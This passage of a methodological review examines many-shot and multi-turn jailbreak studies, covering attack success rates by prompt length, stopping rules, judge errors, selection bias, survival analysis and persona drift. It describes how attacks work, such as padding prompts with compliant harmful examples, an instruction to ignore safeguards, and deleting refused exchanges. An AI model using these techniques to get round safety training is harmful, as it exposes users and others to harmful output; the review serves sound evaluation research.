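The slope is the same whether the horizontal axis shows examples or tokens. Two other results are better evidence that content matters. Examples about discrimination alone did not elicit deceptive content, while the same number of examples from every category except deception worked about as well as the standard mix. When Anil and colleagues added a warning to a prompt with 205 examples, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 2%, even though the warning made the prompt slightly longer.

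### Can training flatten the slope?

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reports the same kind of power law in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The tests used up to 48 examples and 100 target requests from each of four datasets, three of harmful questions and one in which the assistant insults the user. The model was highly vulnerable at the maximum length.

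They then trained the model on about 4,000 conversations, including some many-shot prompts that end in a proper reply. This almost eliminated the harmful replies. For insults, the slope went from −0.013 to a practically flat 0.001, but for one set of harmful questions the slope was still clearly negative. In Anil and colleagues' experiments, similar training had changed only the intercept.

The range of lengths may explain the disagreement. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts with up to 10 examples and tested with up to 30, so the model had to generalize to longer prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts with as many examples as they used in testing. They project that the trained model would start to fail at around 256 examples on one dataset, but that many examples would need about four times the context window they used.

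### Filling the same length in different ways

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, varied prompt length and the number of examples separately. They built sets of 128, 512 and 2,048 harmful examples that each filled about 128,000 tokens, so examples in the smallest set were about 16 times as long as those in the largest. They put 50 harmful requests to six open models, with the examples shuffled into five orders, and scored one reply per request and order. In these main runs, the prompt also began with an instruction to the model to ignore its safeguards.

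| Share of harmful replies | 128 examples, 8,000 tokens | 128 examples, 32,000 tokens | 128 examples, 128,000 tokens | 512 examples, 128,000 tokens | 2,048 examples, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2% | 4% | 92% | 87% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30% | 3% | 2% | 14% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.4% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
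| Llama-3.1-70B | 68% | 4% | 88% | 85% | 80% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that context length is the main factor in whether the attack works. The last three columns partly support this, since a sixteenfold change in the number of examples makes little difference in most models. But in the first three columns, where the number of examples stays at 128, length has no consistent effect across models. As the text grows, the rate rises in Qwen2.5-7B, falls in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, and falls and then rises in Llama-3.1-70B. Only two of the six models are highly vulnerable at the full length.

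The curves aren't monotonic either. Kim and colleagues describe an early peak, a decline and a rebound near the maximum length. With the 512-example set, for instance, Llama-3.1-70B gave harmful replies to 3% of requests with no examples, 49% with two, 0% with 16 and 85% with all 512. Neither a power law nor a safeguard that weakens steadily as text accumulates can produce such a curve.

They also replaced the harmful examples with other material of about the same total length. The table shows the two vulnerable models.

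| What filled about 128,000 tokens | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 512 harmful examples | 87% | 85% |
| 512 harmless examples | 71% | 33% |
| Essays | 68% | 15% |
| Meaningless questions and answers | 10% | 76% |
| Meaningless prose | 18% | 95% |
| One harmful example, repeated | 4% | 79% |
| One harmless example, repeated | 8% | 85% |

Neither learning from harmful examples nor length alone easily explains these results. Llama-3.1-70B failed most often after meaningless prose, which contains no harmful behaviour to copy. At the same length, the rate ranges from 4% to 87% in one model and from 15% to 95% in the other, and the fillers that work best on one tend to work poorly on the other. Length and content seem to interact differently in each model.

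### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent effect of length comes from the last doubling. At about 64,000 tokens of harmful examples, rates ranged from 4% to 22% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 3% to 31% for Llama-3.1-70B. At 128,000 tokens, all were at least 64%. These models may have been breaking down because that is about the longest input they support. Hadeliya and colleagues also saw marked degradation in padded agent tasks from around 100,000 tokens. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepts inputs many times longer, showed no comparable jump in Kim and colleagues' additional tests. Its rate was 31% after 512 harmful examples but only 3% after one harmless example repeated 512 times, so content mattered a great deal in that model.

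A breakdown could also affect the scoring. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether the model had accepted or rejected the request, so a confused reply that never refuses might count as harmful. They found the judge 96% accurate on question-and-answer pairs from existing datasets, but that doesn't establish its accuracy on replies at the edge of a context window.

The hostile instruction accounts for the early peak. When the prompt began with an ordinary instruction to be a helpful chatbot, each of the six models gave harmful replies to at most 2% of requests at up to 64 examples. The late jump remained. At 512 examples, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful replies to 92% of requests and Llama-3.1-70B to 78%.

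The result also depends on which outcome is measured. In Llama-3.1-8B, Kim and colleagues found that harmful replies became steadily more probable as they added examples, while the success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range. Any exact reply of several sentences is so improbable that it can become many times more probable and still almost never occur. Text also tends to become more predictable as the context grows, whether it is harmful or not. A power law in log-probability is therefore weak evidence about how often a model will comply. The success rates that Anil and colleagues measured, which did rise, are stronger evidence.

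But the outcome measure can't explain why Ackerman and Panickssery found Llama-3.1-8B highly vulnerable at 48 examples, while Kim and colleagues recorded no harmful replies from it at 32 or 64. Part of the reason may be how the prompts marked who was speaking. When Ackerman and Panickssery assumed a service that strips the model's own speaker markers from user input, the attack stopped working on three of their four datasets. Kim and colleagues seem to have used ordinary text labels, which would be closer to the attack without those markers. The two studies also used different requests.

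Safety training could explain why harmful examples sometimes work less well than harmless ones. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks. Before this and other fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B was more vulnerable after harmful examples than after harmless ones, as the learning explanation predicts. Kim and colleagues found the reverse in the finished model. Training may have taught it to treat a run of harmful examples as a reason to refuse, without making it equally cautious after other long texts.

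Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, argue for a newer version of the learning explanation, in which harmful examples in the prompt change a model's internal activations much as a small amount of training on them would. In two small models, the activations for a fixed harmful request moved steadily towards those for harmless requests as the number of examples rose from 1 to 16. Adding a single example of a refusal after the request substantially reduced the attack's success, which would be surprising if the attack worked because of the amount of text.

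The mathematical argument is less convincing. Chen and colleagues' approximation for the change in activations is:

change ≈ −(step size ÷ N) × sum of the effects of the N examples

The formula averages over the examples, so 16 similar examples would have the same effect as one unless the step size also grew. It therefore doesn't explain why more examples make the attack stronger. Comparing the results with those from 1 to 16 harmless examples of equal length would also help show whether the movement depends on harmful content.

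### Selection in the test requests

Many-shot tests can have selection bias even though no conversation ends early, because researchers choose which requests to test. Kim and colleagues wanted unambiguously harmful requests, so they first tested candidates on several models with no examples and the ordinary instruction. They kept only requests that the models refused, 50 in all.

Suppose a model refuses a certain request 90% of the time. If it refuses on the first try, the request enters the test set with an apparent compliance rate of zero. On any later try, the model still has a 10% chance of answering. A researcher who added context between the two tries would see compliance rise from 0% to 10% through regression to the mean, although the model's underlying refusal rate had not changed.

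For a whole set of requests, the expected compliance rate on a retest is:

retest rate = sum of p × (1 − p)^k ÷ sum of (1 − p)^k

Here p is the model's fixed chance of answering a given request, and k is the number of refusals in a row that a request needs to enter the set. In an example with 100 candidate requests, p is 0 for 60 of them, 0.1 for 30, and 0.5 for the other 10.

| Refusals required | Requests kept, on average | Apparent compliance at selection | Compliance on a retest |
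|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 0% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 78 | 0% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 70 | 0% | 1.5% |

Repeated draws reduce the bias but don't remove it, and they also leave a set of requests on which the model is unusually firm. A better remedy is a held-out baseline, in which researchers use some draws to choose the requests, discard those draws, and take new ones to measure the rate with no examples. In the first row, that rate would be 5.7%, and it would stay the same at every length if the model didn't change. Researchers could also choose requests by their wording, without looking at any model's replies.

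The number of draws needed depends on how much the replies vary. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small models, five times at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls randomness in word choice). A judge labeled each reply a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. At temperature 0, which Kim and colleagues used, the label changed at least once for 5.1% of requests with Llama-3.1-8B and 9.2% with Qwen2.5-7B. At temperature 1, it changed for 23.6% and 22.8%. Some of these changes were the judge's errors. For Llama-3.1-8B, one draw matched the majority label 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1, so Larsen recommends more draws at higher temperatures.

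Repeating the same request enough times can by itself produce a high attack success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) drew 100 replies to each unchanged request at temperature 0.8. The attack success rate was 100% when they searched the replies for keywords and 50% when a language model judged them.

Selection explains very little of Kim and colleagues' curves. With the ordinary instruction they had used for selection, the rates were close to zero from no examples up to 64. Selection would produce a single step between the first draw and the next, followed by a flat line, so it can't explain why Qwen2.5-7B jumped from 10% to 92% between 256 and 512 examples. In the main runs, models answered 2% to 36% of the requests with no examples, but most of that must come from the hostile instruction.

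### Models released in 2026

It is unclear whether either finding holds for models released in 2026. Chen and colleagues published their study in May 2026, but their main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2024 or 2025. Developers have since had time to train against the attack, and context windows have grown, so the old success rates and the 128,000-token jump may not carry over.

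*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* provides the closest recent evidence. It tested whether models refuse harmful aims they have to infer, and found that longer reasoning improved refusals only to a limited extent. The test contained no series of compliant examples, so it can't show whether hundreds of them would still change a current model's answer. To find out, researchers could give current models harmful and harmless examples of equal length, well below the context window limit, and measure the baseline with new draws.

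## Multi-turn attack results: stopping rules, budgets and repeated attempts

In an automated attack test, a program plays the attacker. It sends a message to the model under test, a judge scores the reply, and the program writes its next message. Most tests end at the first reply that the judge counts as a success, or when the attacker has used up its budget, which is the number of turns or messages the researchers allow. Stopping at success saves money, but it means that a conversation reaches turn 8 only if the model held out for the first seven turns. Later turns therefore lose the requests on which the model tends to give way. When users leave after a refusal, later turns instead lose the requests that the model tends to refuse.

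### One unchanging model, two opposite curves

Suppose researchers attack a model with 1,000 harmful requests, or targets. Half are easy targets, where the model complies with probability 0.5 on any given turn, and half are hard targets, where it complies with probability 0.05. These probabilities stay the same throughout the conversation, and each attack stops at its first success.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
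|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks still running | 1,000 | 725 | 576 | 491 | 438 |
| Share of these on easy targets | 50% | 34% | 22% | 13% | 7% |
| First successes | 275 | 149 | 85 | 53 | 36 |
| Hazard | 27.5% | 20.5% | 14.8% | 10.7% | 8.2% |
| Cumulative failure rate | 27.5% | 42% | 51% | 56% | 60% |

The hazard falls because the easy targets drop out, which makes the model seem more resistant as the conversation goes on. The cumulative rate rises because the attacker keeps trying, which makes the model seem to weaken.

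If the attacks continued after a success, as in Salmani and Lewis's 51-turn runs, 27.5% of replies would be unsafe at every turn.

### When length gives away the outcome

*PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) shows how strongly a stopping rule can tie a conversation's length to its result. Ozmen and Majumdar ran 7,525 simulated attacks of up to eight turns each on four models, and 69.6% succeeded. The successful attacks lasted 3.3 turns on average, while every failed attack ran for all eight.

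One study examined whether the course of a conversation shows if an attack will succeed. It converted each message into a list of numbers representing its wording or meaning, treated these lists as points along a path, and measured the path's shape. A classifier then used the measurements to separate successful attacks from failed ones.

The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.991. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Almost all of this performance came from conversation length. Leaving out the number of turns made no difference, because the total length of the path also grows with each turn. A rule that predicts success whenever a conversation ends before turn 8 would also be nearly perfect, but it would be useless as a warning because it has to wait for the attack to end.

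Ozmen and Majumdar then cut all conversations to their first six turns and dropped those that had ended sooner. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. Trimming removes length as a direct clue, but it leaves a selected sample. Attacks succeeded in only 21.9% of the 2,926 conversations that lasted at least six turns. By these figures, the trimmed sample keeps nearly all of the failures but only about 12% of the successes, those that took at least six turns.

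The invented example has much the same pattern. After eight turns, 67% of all its attacks would have succeeded, but only 17% of those that reached turn 6 would have. Attacks on most of the easy targets had already succeeded by then, so a reader who compared the two percentages might wrongly conclude that long attacks work badly.

The trimmed sample also has a different mix of models. Attacks succeeded 48% of the time against gpt-oss-120b but about 80% against two of the other models. If each model faced a quarter of the attacks, gpt-oss-120b accounts for over 40% of the failures. Since the classifier also used the models' replies, it may have partly learned to recognize which model wrote them.

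To estimate how much of the original signal came from length, Ozmen and Majumdar converted each AUROC into a distance between the average success and the average failure, and assumed that the squared distances add up:

3.35² (all features) ≈ 3.27² (length) + 0.74² (shape)

By this calculation, length accounts for about 95% of the squared distance. But the shape figure comes only from attacks that succeeded slowly, and those that succeeded early may look quite different.

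The same problem affects the early-warning result. With only the first two turns of the trimmed conversations, the classifier's AUROC was still 0.61. But a live monitor at turn 2 would also encounter attacks that are about to succeed at turn 3, 4 or 5, and this sample contains none of them. A better test would take every attack still running after turn 2 and use the classifier to predict from those two turns which ones later succeed. It would also include ordinary conversations, because all 7,525 conversations here were attacks and the results can't show how often such a monitor would flag harmless users.

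### A longer conversation has more chances to fail

In *SAGE*, Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025) tested seven models using simulated users with 32 different personalities who tried to draw out harmful replies. They divided 6,300 conversations evenly among limits of five, six and seven turns. Their defect rate, the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply, was 5.7% at five turns, 6.7% at six and 7.9% at seven, and they concluded that harm steadily increases with conversation length.

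A constant risk would produce almost the same numbers. If 5.7% of conversations fail within five turns, and the risk is the same at every turn and in every conversation, it must be about 1.17% per turn:

1 − (1 − 0.0117)⁵ ≈ 5.7%

The same per-turn risk gives 6.8% over six turns and 7.9% over seven. Jindal and colleagues mention that longer attacks may simply have more opportunities to succeed.

This doesn't prove that the risk was constant. If some conversations were much more likely to fail than others, the defect rate would grow more slowly than this calculation predicts, so selection could offset a small real increase in risk. The two Phi-3 models may be an exception. Their defect rate rose from 6.6% to 11.5%, whereas a constant risk would have raised it to 9.1%. With only about 600 Phi-3 conversations at each limit, that gap could be due to chance.

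The refusal rate also rose, for example from 13.8% to 19.7% for GPT-4o. If a single refusal is enough for a conversation to count as refused, extra turns would raise this rate as well. Longer conversations alone can therefore make a model appear to become both less safe and more cautious.

Jindal and colleagues released their conversations, so other researchers could count first failures at each turn and calculate the defect rate by turn 5 in the seven-turn conversations. That rate should be close to 5.7% if the limit itself made no difference.

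### Averages that leave out failed attacks

The average number of turns before success can mislead as a measure of how quickly an attack works, because it leaves out every failed attempt. Suppose that 10 of 100 attempts succeed at turn 3 and another 10 at turn 9, for an average of 6. If a change to the attack eliminates the late successes, the average falls to 3. This makes the attack look twice as fast, although it succeeds half as often and no attempt succeeds sooner.

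In *MUSE*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a case where counting only successful attacks made one method look faster. They tested six models that accept images as well as text, some of which also accept audio and video, with 200 harmful requests and a limit of ten turns. They compared attacks that used only text with attacks that switched between media from turn to turn. Successful attacks took fewer turns on average with switching for all six models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average fell from 5.8 to 4.5. But when they included unsuccessful attacks, they found no evidence that switching worked sooner or more often. Averaged over the models, the success rate was 24.0% with switching and 28.5% without.

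One remedy is to count each unsuccessful attack as lasting for the full budget. In the invented example, the average would then rise from 9.2 turns before the change to 9.3 after it, so the change would make the attack slightly slower. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents that may assist with illicit tasks, uses a closely related summary. It plots the share of attacks that have succeeded by each attempt, keeping unsuccessful attacks in the denominator, and measures the area under the curve. A larger area means that successes are more common, earlier or both.

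When a judge decides where an attack ends, its errors also affect when attacks appear to succeed. In a sample that Wang and colleagues checked by hand, human raters agreed with only 58% of the judge's labels of full compliance. Most of the uncertainty was about whether a reply was fully or only partly harmful. A false success ends the attack, so nobody learns how the model would have replied next. More turns also give the judge more chances to make this mistake. If it wrongly reported a success for 1% of replies, about 10% of ten-turn attacks on a perfectly safe model would appear to work.

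### Refusals that disappear from the transcript

Some attack programs delete a refused exchange and try again from the same point in the conversation. In *PsychoPass*, the program could do this twice per attack, and the stored conversations contain only the exchanges that remained. Suppose an attacker sends ten messages, the model refuses two, and the program deletes both exchanges. The transcript shows eight turns and no refusals, though the model refused 20% of the messages, and a success recorded at turn 8 may have come on the tenth try.

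A limit on deletions can make a model seem to become more cautious as a conversation goes on. If the attacking program removes the first two refusals but has to keep the third, refusals will appear only later in the transcript, because the program has run out of deletions.

Deletion changes the experiment as well as the record, because the study then measures how a model behaves without its earlier refusals in context. Jordan's results suggest this could matter, since an earlier refusal raised compliance in some models and lowered it in others. Researchers should count every message sent and keep a record of the deleted exchanges. *MUSE*, for example, records for each turn whether the program went back and retried.

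### What remains when budgets and judges are equal

*MT-JailBench* tested five published attack methods on the same 159 harmful requests. Each method ran first with the settings from its own paper, which allowed up to 50 messages, and then with a limit of ten messages and no restarts. Under the tighter limits, success rates on four models fell by 12 to 36 percentage points for three of the methods and changed by less than eight points for the other two.

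They also had three judges score the replies. The table shows how much the results for GPT-4o depend on both choices.

| Attack method | Up to 50 messages, the method's own judge | Up to 10 messages, the method's own judge | Up to 10 messages, all three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 59.8% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% |
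| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 19.5% |

Crescendo moves from fourth place to first, and Foot-In-The-Door drops from third place to last. Much of the difference between the published success rates must therefore come from how long the attackers tried and what counted as success.

The methods still differ widely after these corrections, so the way an attack is carried out matters too. When the researchers swapped one component at a time, the one that writes the messages made the most difference. The two strongest methods write each message in response to the conversation so far, while the other three plan their messages in advance. Adapting to the conversation gives the attacker an advantage, but it isn't evidence that a long history weakens the model, because *MT-JailBench* has no condition in which the model receives the same messages without the history.

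Repeating a whole attack from the start also raised the success rate. An attacker that used one general strategy, with random variation between runs, eventually did about as well as one that tried a new strategy each time. A study that reports only the best of several runs should therefore also report the number of runs.

### How survival analysis handles unfinished conversations

Survival analysis was developed for questions such as how long patients live after treatment, when some are still alive at the end of the study. Those patients' survival times are called censored, because researchers know only that death comes after the last observation. In a safety test, a conversation that ends without a failure is also censored, because nobody knows whether the model would have failed later.

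The Kaplan–Meier estimator uses each conversation for as long as it lasts:

share with no failure by turn t = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

Here d is the number of first failures at a turn, and n is the number of conversations that reach that turn without an earlier failure. The table shows an invented example with 100 conversations.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
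| Reach the turn with no earlier failure (n) | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Fail for the first time (d) | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| End after the turn without a failure | 30 | 18 | 24 |
| Kaplan–Meier share with no failure | 90% | 72% | 57.6% |

The estimated cumulative failure rate by turn 3 is 42.4%. Dividing the 28 failures by all 100 conversations gives 28%, which treats the 48 conversations that ended early as if they would have stayed safe. Leaving out those 48 gives 54% (28 of 52), which is too high because it still includes conversations that failed early but excludes those that ended early without failing.

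If users left because the model kept refusing, the dropout is informative and the 42.4% estimate is probably too high. Without any assumption about the dropout, the true figure could be anywhere from 28% to 76%.

If every attack in a test either succeeds or reaches the same turn limit, censoring occurs only at that limit. The Kaplan–Meier curve then equals the share of attacks that have not yet succeeded, as in the example with 1,000 targets. It gives no information about later turns.

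Censoring is a particular problem for rare failures. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) counts how many replies a model gives to the same prompt before the first unsafe one. If the chance of an unsafe reply is one in a million and researchers draw ten replies, they will almost certainly see no failure. But a model that fails 25% of the time would also give ten safe replies in a row about 6% of the time, so ten safe replies don't rule out a much higher risk.

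To estimate how the risk depends on the turn and on other factors, researchers can fit a hazard model. They make one row of data for each turn a conversation reaches without an earlier failure, and mark whether the first failure occurs there. A common form is:

log(h ÷ (1 − h)) = a(t) + b × x

Here h is the hazard, a(t) sets the baseline risk at each turn, and x is a recorded feature, such as which model is under test. If b is positive, the feature is associated with higher risk. The hazard model can adjust for recorded features, but not for unrecorded differences between requests.

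### Why hazards can mislead

Unrecorded differences can distort a comparison even when two models receive identical requests. Suppose model A behaves as in the example with 1,000 targets, and model B is half as likely to comply on each target, with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.025.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard for model A | 27.5% | 14.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| Hazard for model B | 13.8% | 10.9% | 8.3% | 7.3% |
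| Hazard ratio, A to B | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

On any given target, model A is twice as likely as model B to fail at every turn. Yet by turn 5, A's overall hazard is slightly lower than B's. Vaupel and Yashin described the same kind of reversal in death rates. The cumulative failure rates stay in the correct order, at 60% for A and 44% for B after five turns.

Hernán described this problem in a 2010 commentary on medical research. *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* explains that unobserved differences in susceptibility can make the hazard ratio of a harmful treatment fall over time, even below 1, although the treatment remains harmful throughout. *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* shows that this can happen even in a randomized trial. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in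 practice* illustrates the problem with hypothetical trials of a breast-cancer therapy that works in only one of two equal-sized groups of patients.

If individual risks differ but stay constant, the combined hazard can only fall or stay level. Those differences alone could therefore explain a falling hazard, but a rising one means that something else has changed, such as the model's behaviour, the attacker's skill or the requests. In Jamil and Schmitt's scripts, for instance, the hazard roughly doubled from turn 1 to turn 2, when the user's questions changed.

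Repeated attacks on the same target help separate these explanations. If some targets give way quickly every time and others almost never do, the differences between them are lasting. Researchers can then add a term for each target to the hazard model. With only one attack per target, the result depends heavily on assumptions about how much the targets differ.

### Survival studies of language models

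Li and colleagues studied models under pressure to abandon correct answers, using 700 questions and 36,951 turns. They kept only conversations in which the first answer was correct, so selection occurs before the pressure begins. For a weaker model, the remaining conversations may mostly involve easy questions, plus some that it guessed correctly. Lucky guesses are likely to change early, which would raise the hazard in the first few turns.

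Larger total shifts in the user's messages appeared to protect against failure, and Li and colleagues considered the effect genuine because two kinds of survival model agreed. But both models used the same surviving conversations, so they could share a selection bias. One model summarizes the shifts over each conversation, and if that summary covers only the turns before a failure, conversations that last longer will have larger totals almost by definition. The paper also reports that conversations in the top quarter for total shift typically failed after 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 for those at low risk, which seems to contradict a protective effect.

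The analysis is more convincing as a method of prediction. In 140 test conversations, a monitor based on one of the survival models raised an alert before failure in 76% of the conversations that failed, typically two turns ahead, and raised false alerts in 19% of the rest. A simpler rule based only on shifts in the messages caught 62% of the failures and raised false alerts in 32% of the safe conversations. A pattern produced by selection can still be used for prediction if the monitor is applied to similar conversations, whether large shifts protect the model or merely mark conversations that were already going well.

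In *SaFeR-Steer*, a conversation fails at the first reply with a safety score below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3. Additional safety training moved these failures to later turns or prevented them within the ten-turn limit. The original and trained models faced the same set of dialogues, so this is reasonable evidence that the training helped. The shape of each model's failure curve is harder to interpret because the dialogues open safely and introduce the risk at different turns. The hazard therefore depends partly on when the script becomes dangerous.

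Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, used a task with no harmful content. At each of 20 steps, a model could either take a small reward and stop, or wait for a larger one. Across 84,540 runs with eight models, 6.2% took the small reward at the first step. About one in six had taken it by the end, so among runs still waiting, the average chance of taking it at each of the other 19 steps was below 1%.

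This drop could mean that models settle into waiting, but a mixture of patient and impatient runs would also produce it. Bogdanov and colleagues gave the models different personas, and the odds of taking the reward at any step were 8.65 times as high for a child as for an adult. Runs with impatient personas would tend to end early, leaving the patient ones. Two of the models also had a second period of higher risk near the end, which constant differences between runs cannot explain. The models were told which step they had reached, so they may have responded to the approaching end instead of the length of the history.

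Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, measured the time to a successful jailbreak in three models. One degraded rapidly under repeated attacks, while the other two were moderately vulnerable throughout. A survival curve can fall steeply even if the model isn't getting worse. With a constant hazard of 30% per turn, about half of all conversations would fail within two turns.

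### How constant risks produce a power law

The same mixing of easy and hard targets affects repeated attempts that share no conversation at all. If a model gives way on a request with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts fail is:

(1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. In several studies, however, the average over many requests followed a power law, which falls much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* attributes the difference to variation in p across requests. Requests with a high p usually succeed within a few attempts, so after many attempts the average depends almost entirely on requests with a very small p.

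A simple case is a set of requests in which every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally common. The average share that has resisted all k attempts is then:

1 ÷ (k + 1)

In the mixed set, 10% of the requests have not succeeded after 9 attempts, and 1% have not succeeded after 99. If p were 0.5 for every request, only 0.2% would remain after 9 attempts. The hazard in the mixed set falls from 1/2 at the first attempt to 1/3 at the second and 1/4 at the third, even though the model does not change.

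More generally, a power law with exponent b appears when the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). The paper finds distributions of roughly this shape for several leading models from 2024, using 159 harmful requests. The exception was Llama 3 8B, where the attack eventually worked on every request, so there was no group of very hard ones and the average fell faster than a power law.

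A power law over attempts therefore doesn't show that a model's safeguards are changing. Researchers can still estimate the distribution of p from a limited number of attempts and use it to predict success rates at much larger budgets. In simulated data, this method gave an error about ten times smaller than fitting a line to the average success rate. The forecast applies to independent attempts, not to turns in one conversation, where each reply can affect the next.

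### Equal tries, with and without history

To find out whether the conversation itself makes an attack more effective, researchers need to give the attacker the same number of tries in both conditions:

effect of history = share of targets that give way within k messages in one conversation − share that give way within k messages, each in a new conversation

Every message counts, including any that the program later deletes. Both conditions should also use the same requests, the same judge and the same program to write the messages. The program should receive all earlier replies in both conditions, so that only the model under test loses the history. For the invented model with constant probabilities, both shares after five messages would be 60%, so the effect of history would be zero.

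A second test takes the attacks that are still running and restarts them in new conversations. In the example, 438 attacks are still running at turn 5, and the hazard is 8.2%. After a restart, 8.2% would also succeed on the first message, because the mix of easy and hard targets is the same. A higher rate after restarting would mean that the earlier conversation had made the model more resistant, and a lower rate would mean that it had made the model less resistant. The message should make sense on its own, or the two conditions would contain different requests.

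*MUSE* comes closest to the first comparison. One method used up to ten attempts, each in a new conversation, and got a full harmful answer to 74.8% of requests. Another used up to ten turns of a single conversation and succeeded on 28.5%, even though it could also retry some refused messages. A single direct request worked 3.1% of the time.

The number of tries alone could account for much of the gap between 3.1% and 28.5%. If every direct request had a 3.1% chance of success, at least one of ten independent repetitions would succeed 27% of the time. This is an upper limit, because the rate would be lower if a few requests accounted for most of the successes. Anyone comparing only the one-message and ten-turn results could easily attribute the whole increase to the conversation.

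The results also don't show that history makes models safer. The two methods used differently written messages, and the difference depended on which model wrote them. On 50 of the requests, replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 as the attacker raised the single-conversation method's success rate from 25% to 69% and the fresh-start method's from 69% to 83%, which narrowed the gap from 44 points to 14. When Wang and colleagues counted partly harmful answers as successes in the main test, the gap was about 20 points instead of 46. Sending self-contained messages from the same attacker with and without the history would remove the difference in writing.

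## Persona drift: length, topic and conversation partner

A model's character can change during a conversation even when nobody is attacking it, which is called persona drift. If the system prompt assigns a character, researchers can use a simple program or an automated judge to check how well each reply fits it. For example, a program can check whether a model told to reply in French still does. If the model has only its default character, a judge can rate how closely its replies resemble those of an ordinary assistant. Researchers with access to the model's internals can also measure how far its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, lie along a direction associated with the default character.

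These measures can disagree. In *Persistent Personas?*, models moved away from their assigned characters but back towards their default one. An internal measure can also miss differences in safety. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found in *The Assistant Axis* that playing an angel and playing a demon moved a model about equally far from its default, but the demon gave more harmful replies. When Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, pushed the activations of Qwen 3 32B back towards the default, a judge rated its replies 0.24 points less assistant-like on a scale from 0 to 3.

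### Two copies of one model in conversation

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of drift from assigned instructions in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of Llama-2-70B-chat talk to each other for eight turns, one as the user and the other as the assistant under test. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply in French or to be joyful. At every turn, they replaced the user's message with a probe in a separate branch of the conversation, and a short program scored the answer from 0 to 1.

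In a test of 200 conversations, the assistant followed its instructions less and less as each conversation went on. GPT-3.5 did better in the same test, but its adherence still fell by about 10%. Dropout can't explain these results, because every conversation ran for all eight turns.

The assistant also began to follow its partner's instructions, which suggests that the partner causes some of the drift. Half of the text came from a model with different instructions, and the assistant may have imitated that model. Li and colleagues repeated the test with a partner that had no system prompt and concluded that the partner's instructions did not explain the drift. However, a partner without instructions still writes like a default assistant, which differs from the assigned behaviour. A scripted user who sent short, neutral messages would be a better control.

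Li and colleagues suggested another cause, a decline in attention to the system prompt. In the smaller Llama-2-7B, they added up the attention shares of all the prompt's tokens:

π = sum of the attention shares on the system prompt

This total share stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If the growing text were simply diluting it, the share would also have fallen steadily within each reply. The partner's messages therefore seem to matter more than the number of tokens.

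Li and colleagues acknowledge that the attention result shows "merely the co-occurrence" of the two declines. Anything else that changes from turn to turn, such as the amount of partner text, would match the drift equally well. The published plot also covers only one of the model's many attention components, in 12 conversations.

To test the idea, they changed the attention directly, replacing π with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%, and the shares of all other tokens shrink to make room. The model then followed its instructions better, so attention to the prompt does affect behaviour. But extra attention to the instructions would probably help even if something else, such as the partner's text, had caused the drift.

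The timing also fits the attention explanation poorly. When the two methods reduced general knowledge by similar amounts, the adjustment worked better than repeating the system prompt early in the conversation, but repetition worked better later. If fading attention were the main cause, the adjustment should have had its biggest advantage late in the conversation. The conversation partner explains this study's results at least as well as length does.

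### Measuring the default character from inside

Lu and colleagues studied drift from the default character in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They built their internal measure in four steps:

1. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 characters, such as a bard, a ghost and a consultant. They put the same 240 questions to the model under every prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per character.
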